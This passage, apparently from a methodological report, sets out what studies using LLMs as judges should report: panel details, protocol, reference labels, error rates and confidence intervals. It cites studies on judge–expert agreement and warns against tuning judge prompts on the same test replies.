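| Panel | Who the people were, what they knew, how the researchers recruited them, and how well they agreed with each other |
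| Protocol | The exact question, what each judge could see, whether people could mark several answers, and the model's version and prompt |
| Reference | Whether the model's score uses one person, an average or a majority, and how a held-out person scores against the same reference |
| Both error rates | The full table of counts, separately for each community and norm |
| Uncertainty | The number of items and ratings, with a confidence interval for every main result |

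*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares a judge's labels with the combined labels of five experts. For each quality, it reports the judge's kappa with an interval, next to the range of kappas between pairs of experts. For whether an answer was memorised, the judge's kappa was 0.77, and the kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. It also reports the judge's agreement with each expert individually (0.66 to 0.88), which is a fairer comparison with the agreement between experts.

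Many studies provide far less. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies used no human experts to check the judge, and the median study used three. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that checked a judge only in English and then relied on it in other languages. A forum in one of those languages would have no evidence about the judge's errors in its language.

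Chehbouni and colleagues' reporting questions also cover whether the test items included hard cases, whether the criteria changed while developers were tuning the judge, and when the developers stopped tuning. A developer who keeps rewriting the prompt until the judge passes on the same 100 replies has fitted the prompt to those replies. The error rates in the report should come from replies that nobody used for tuning.
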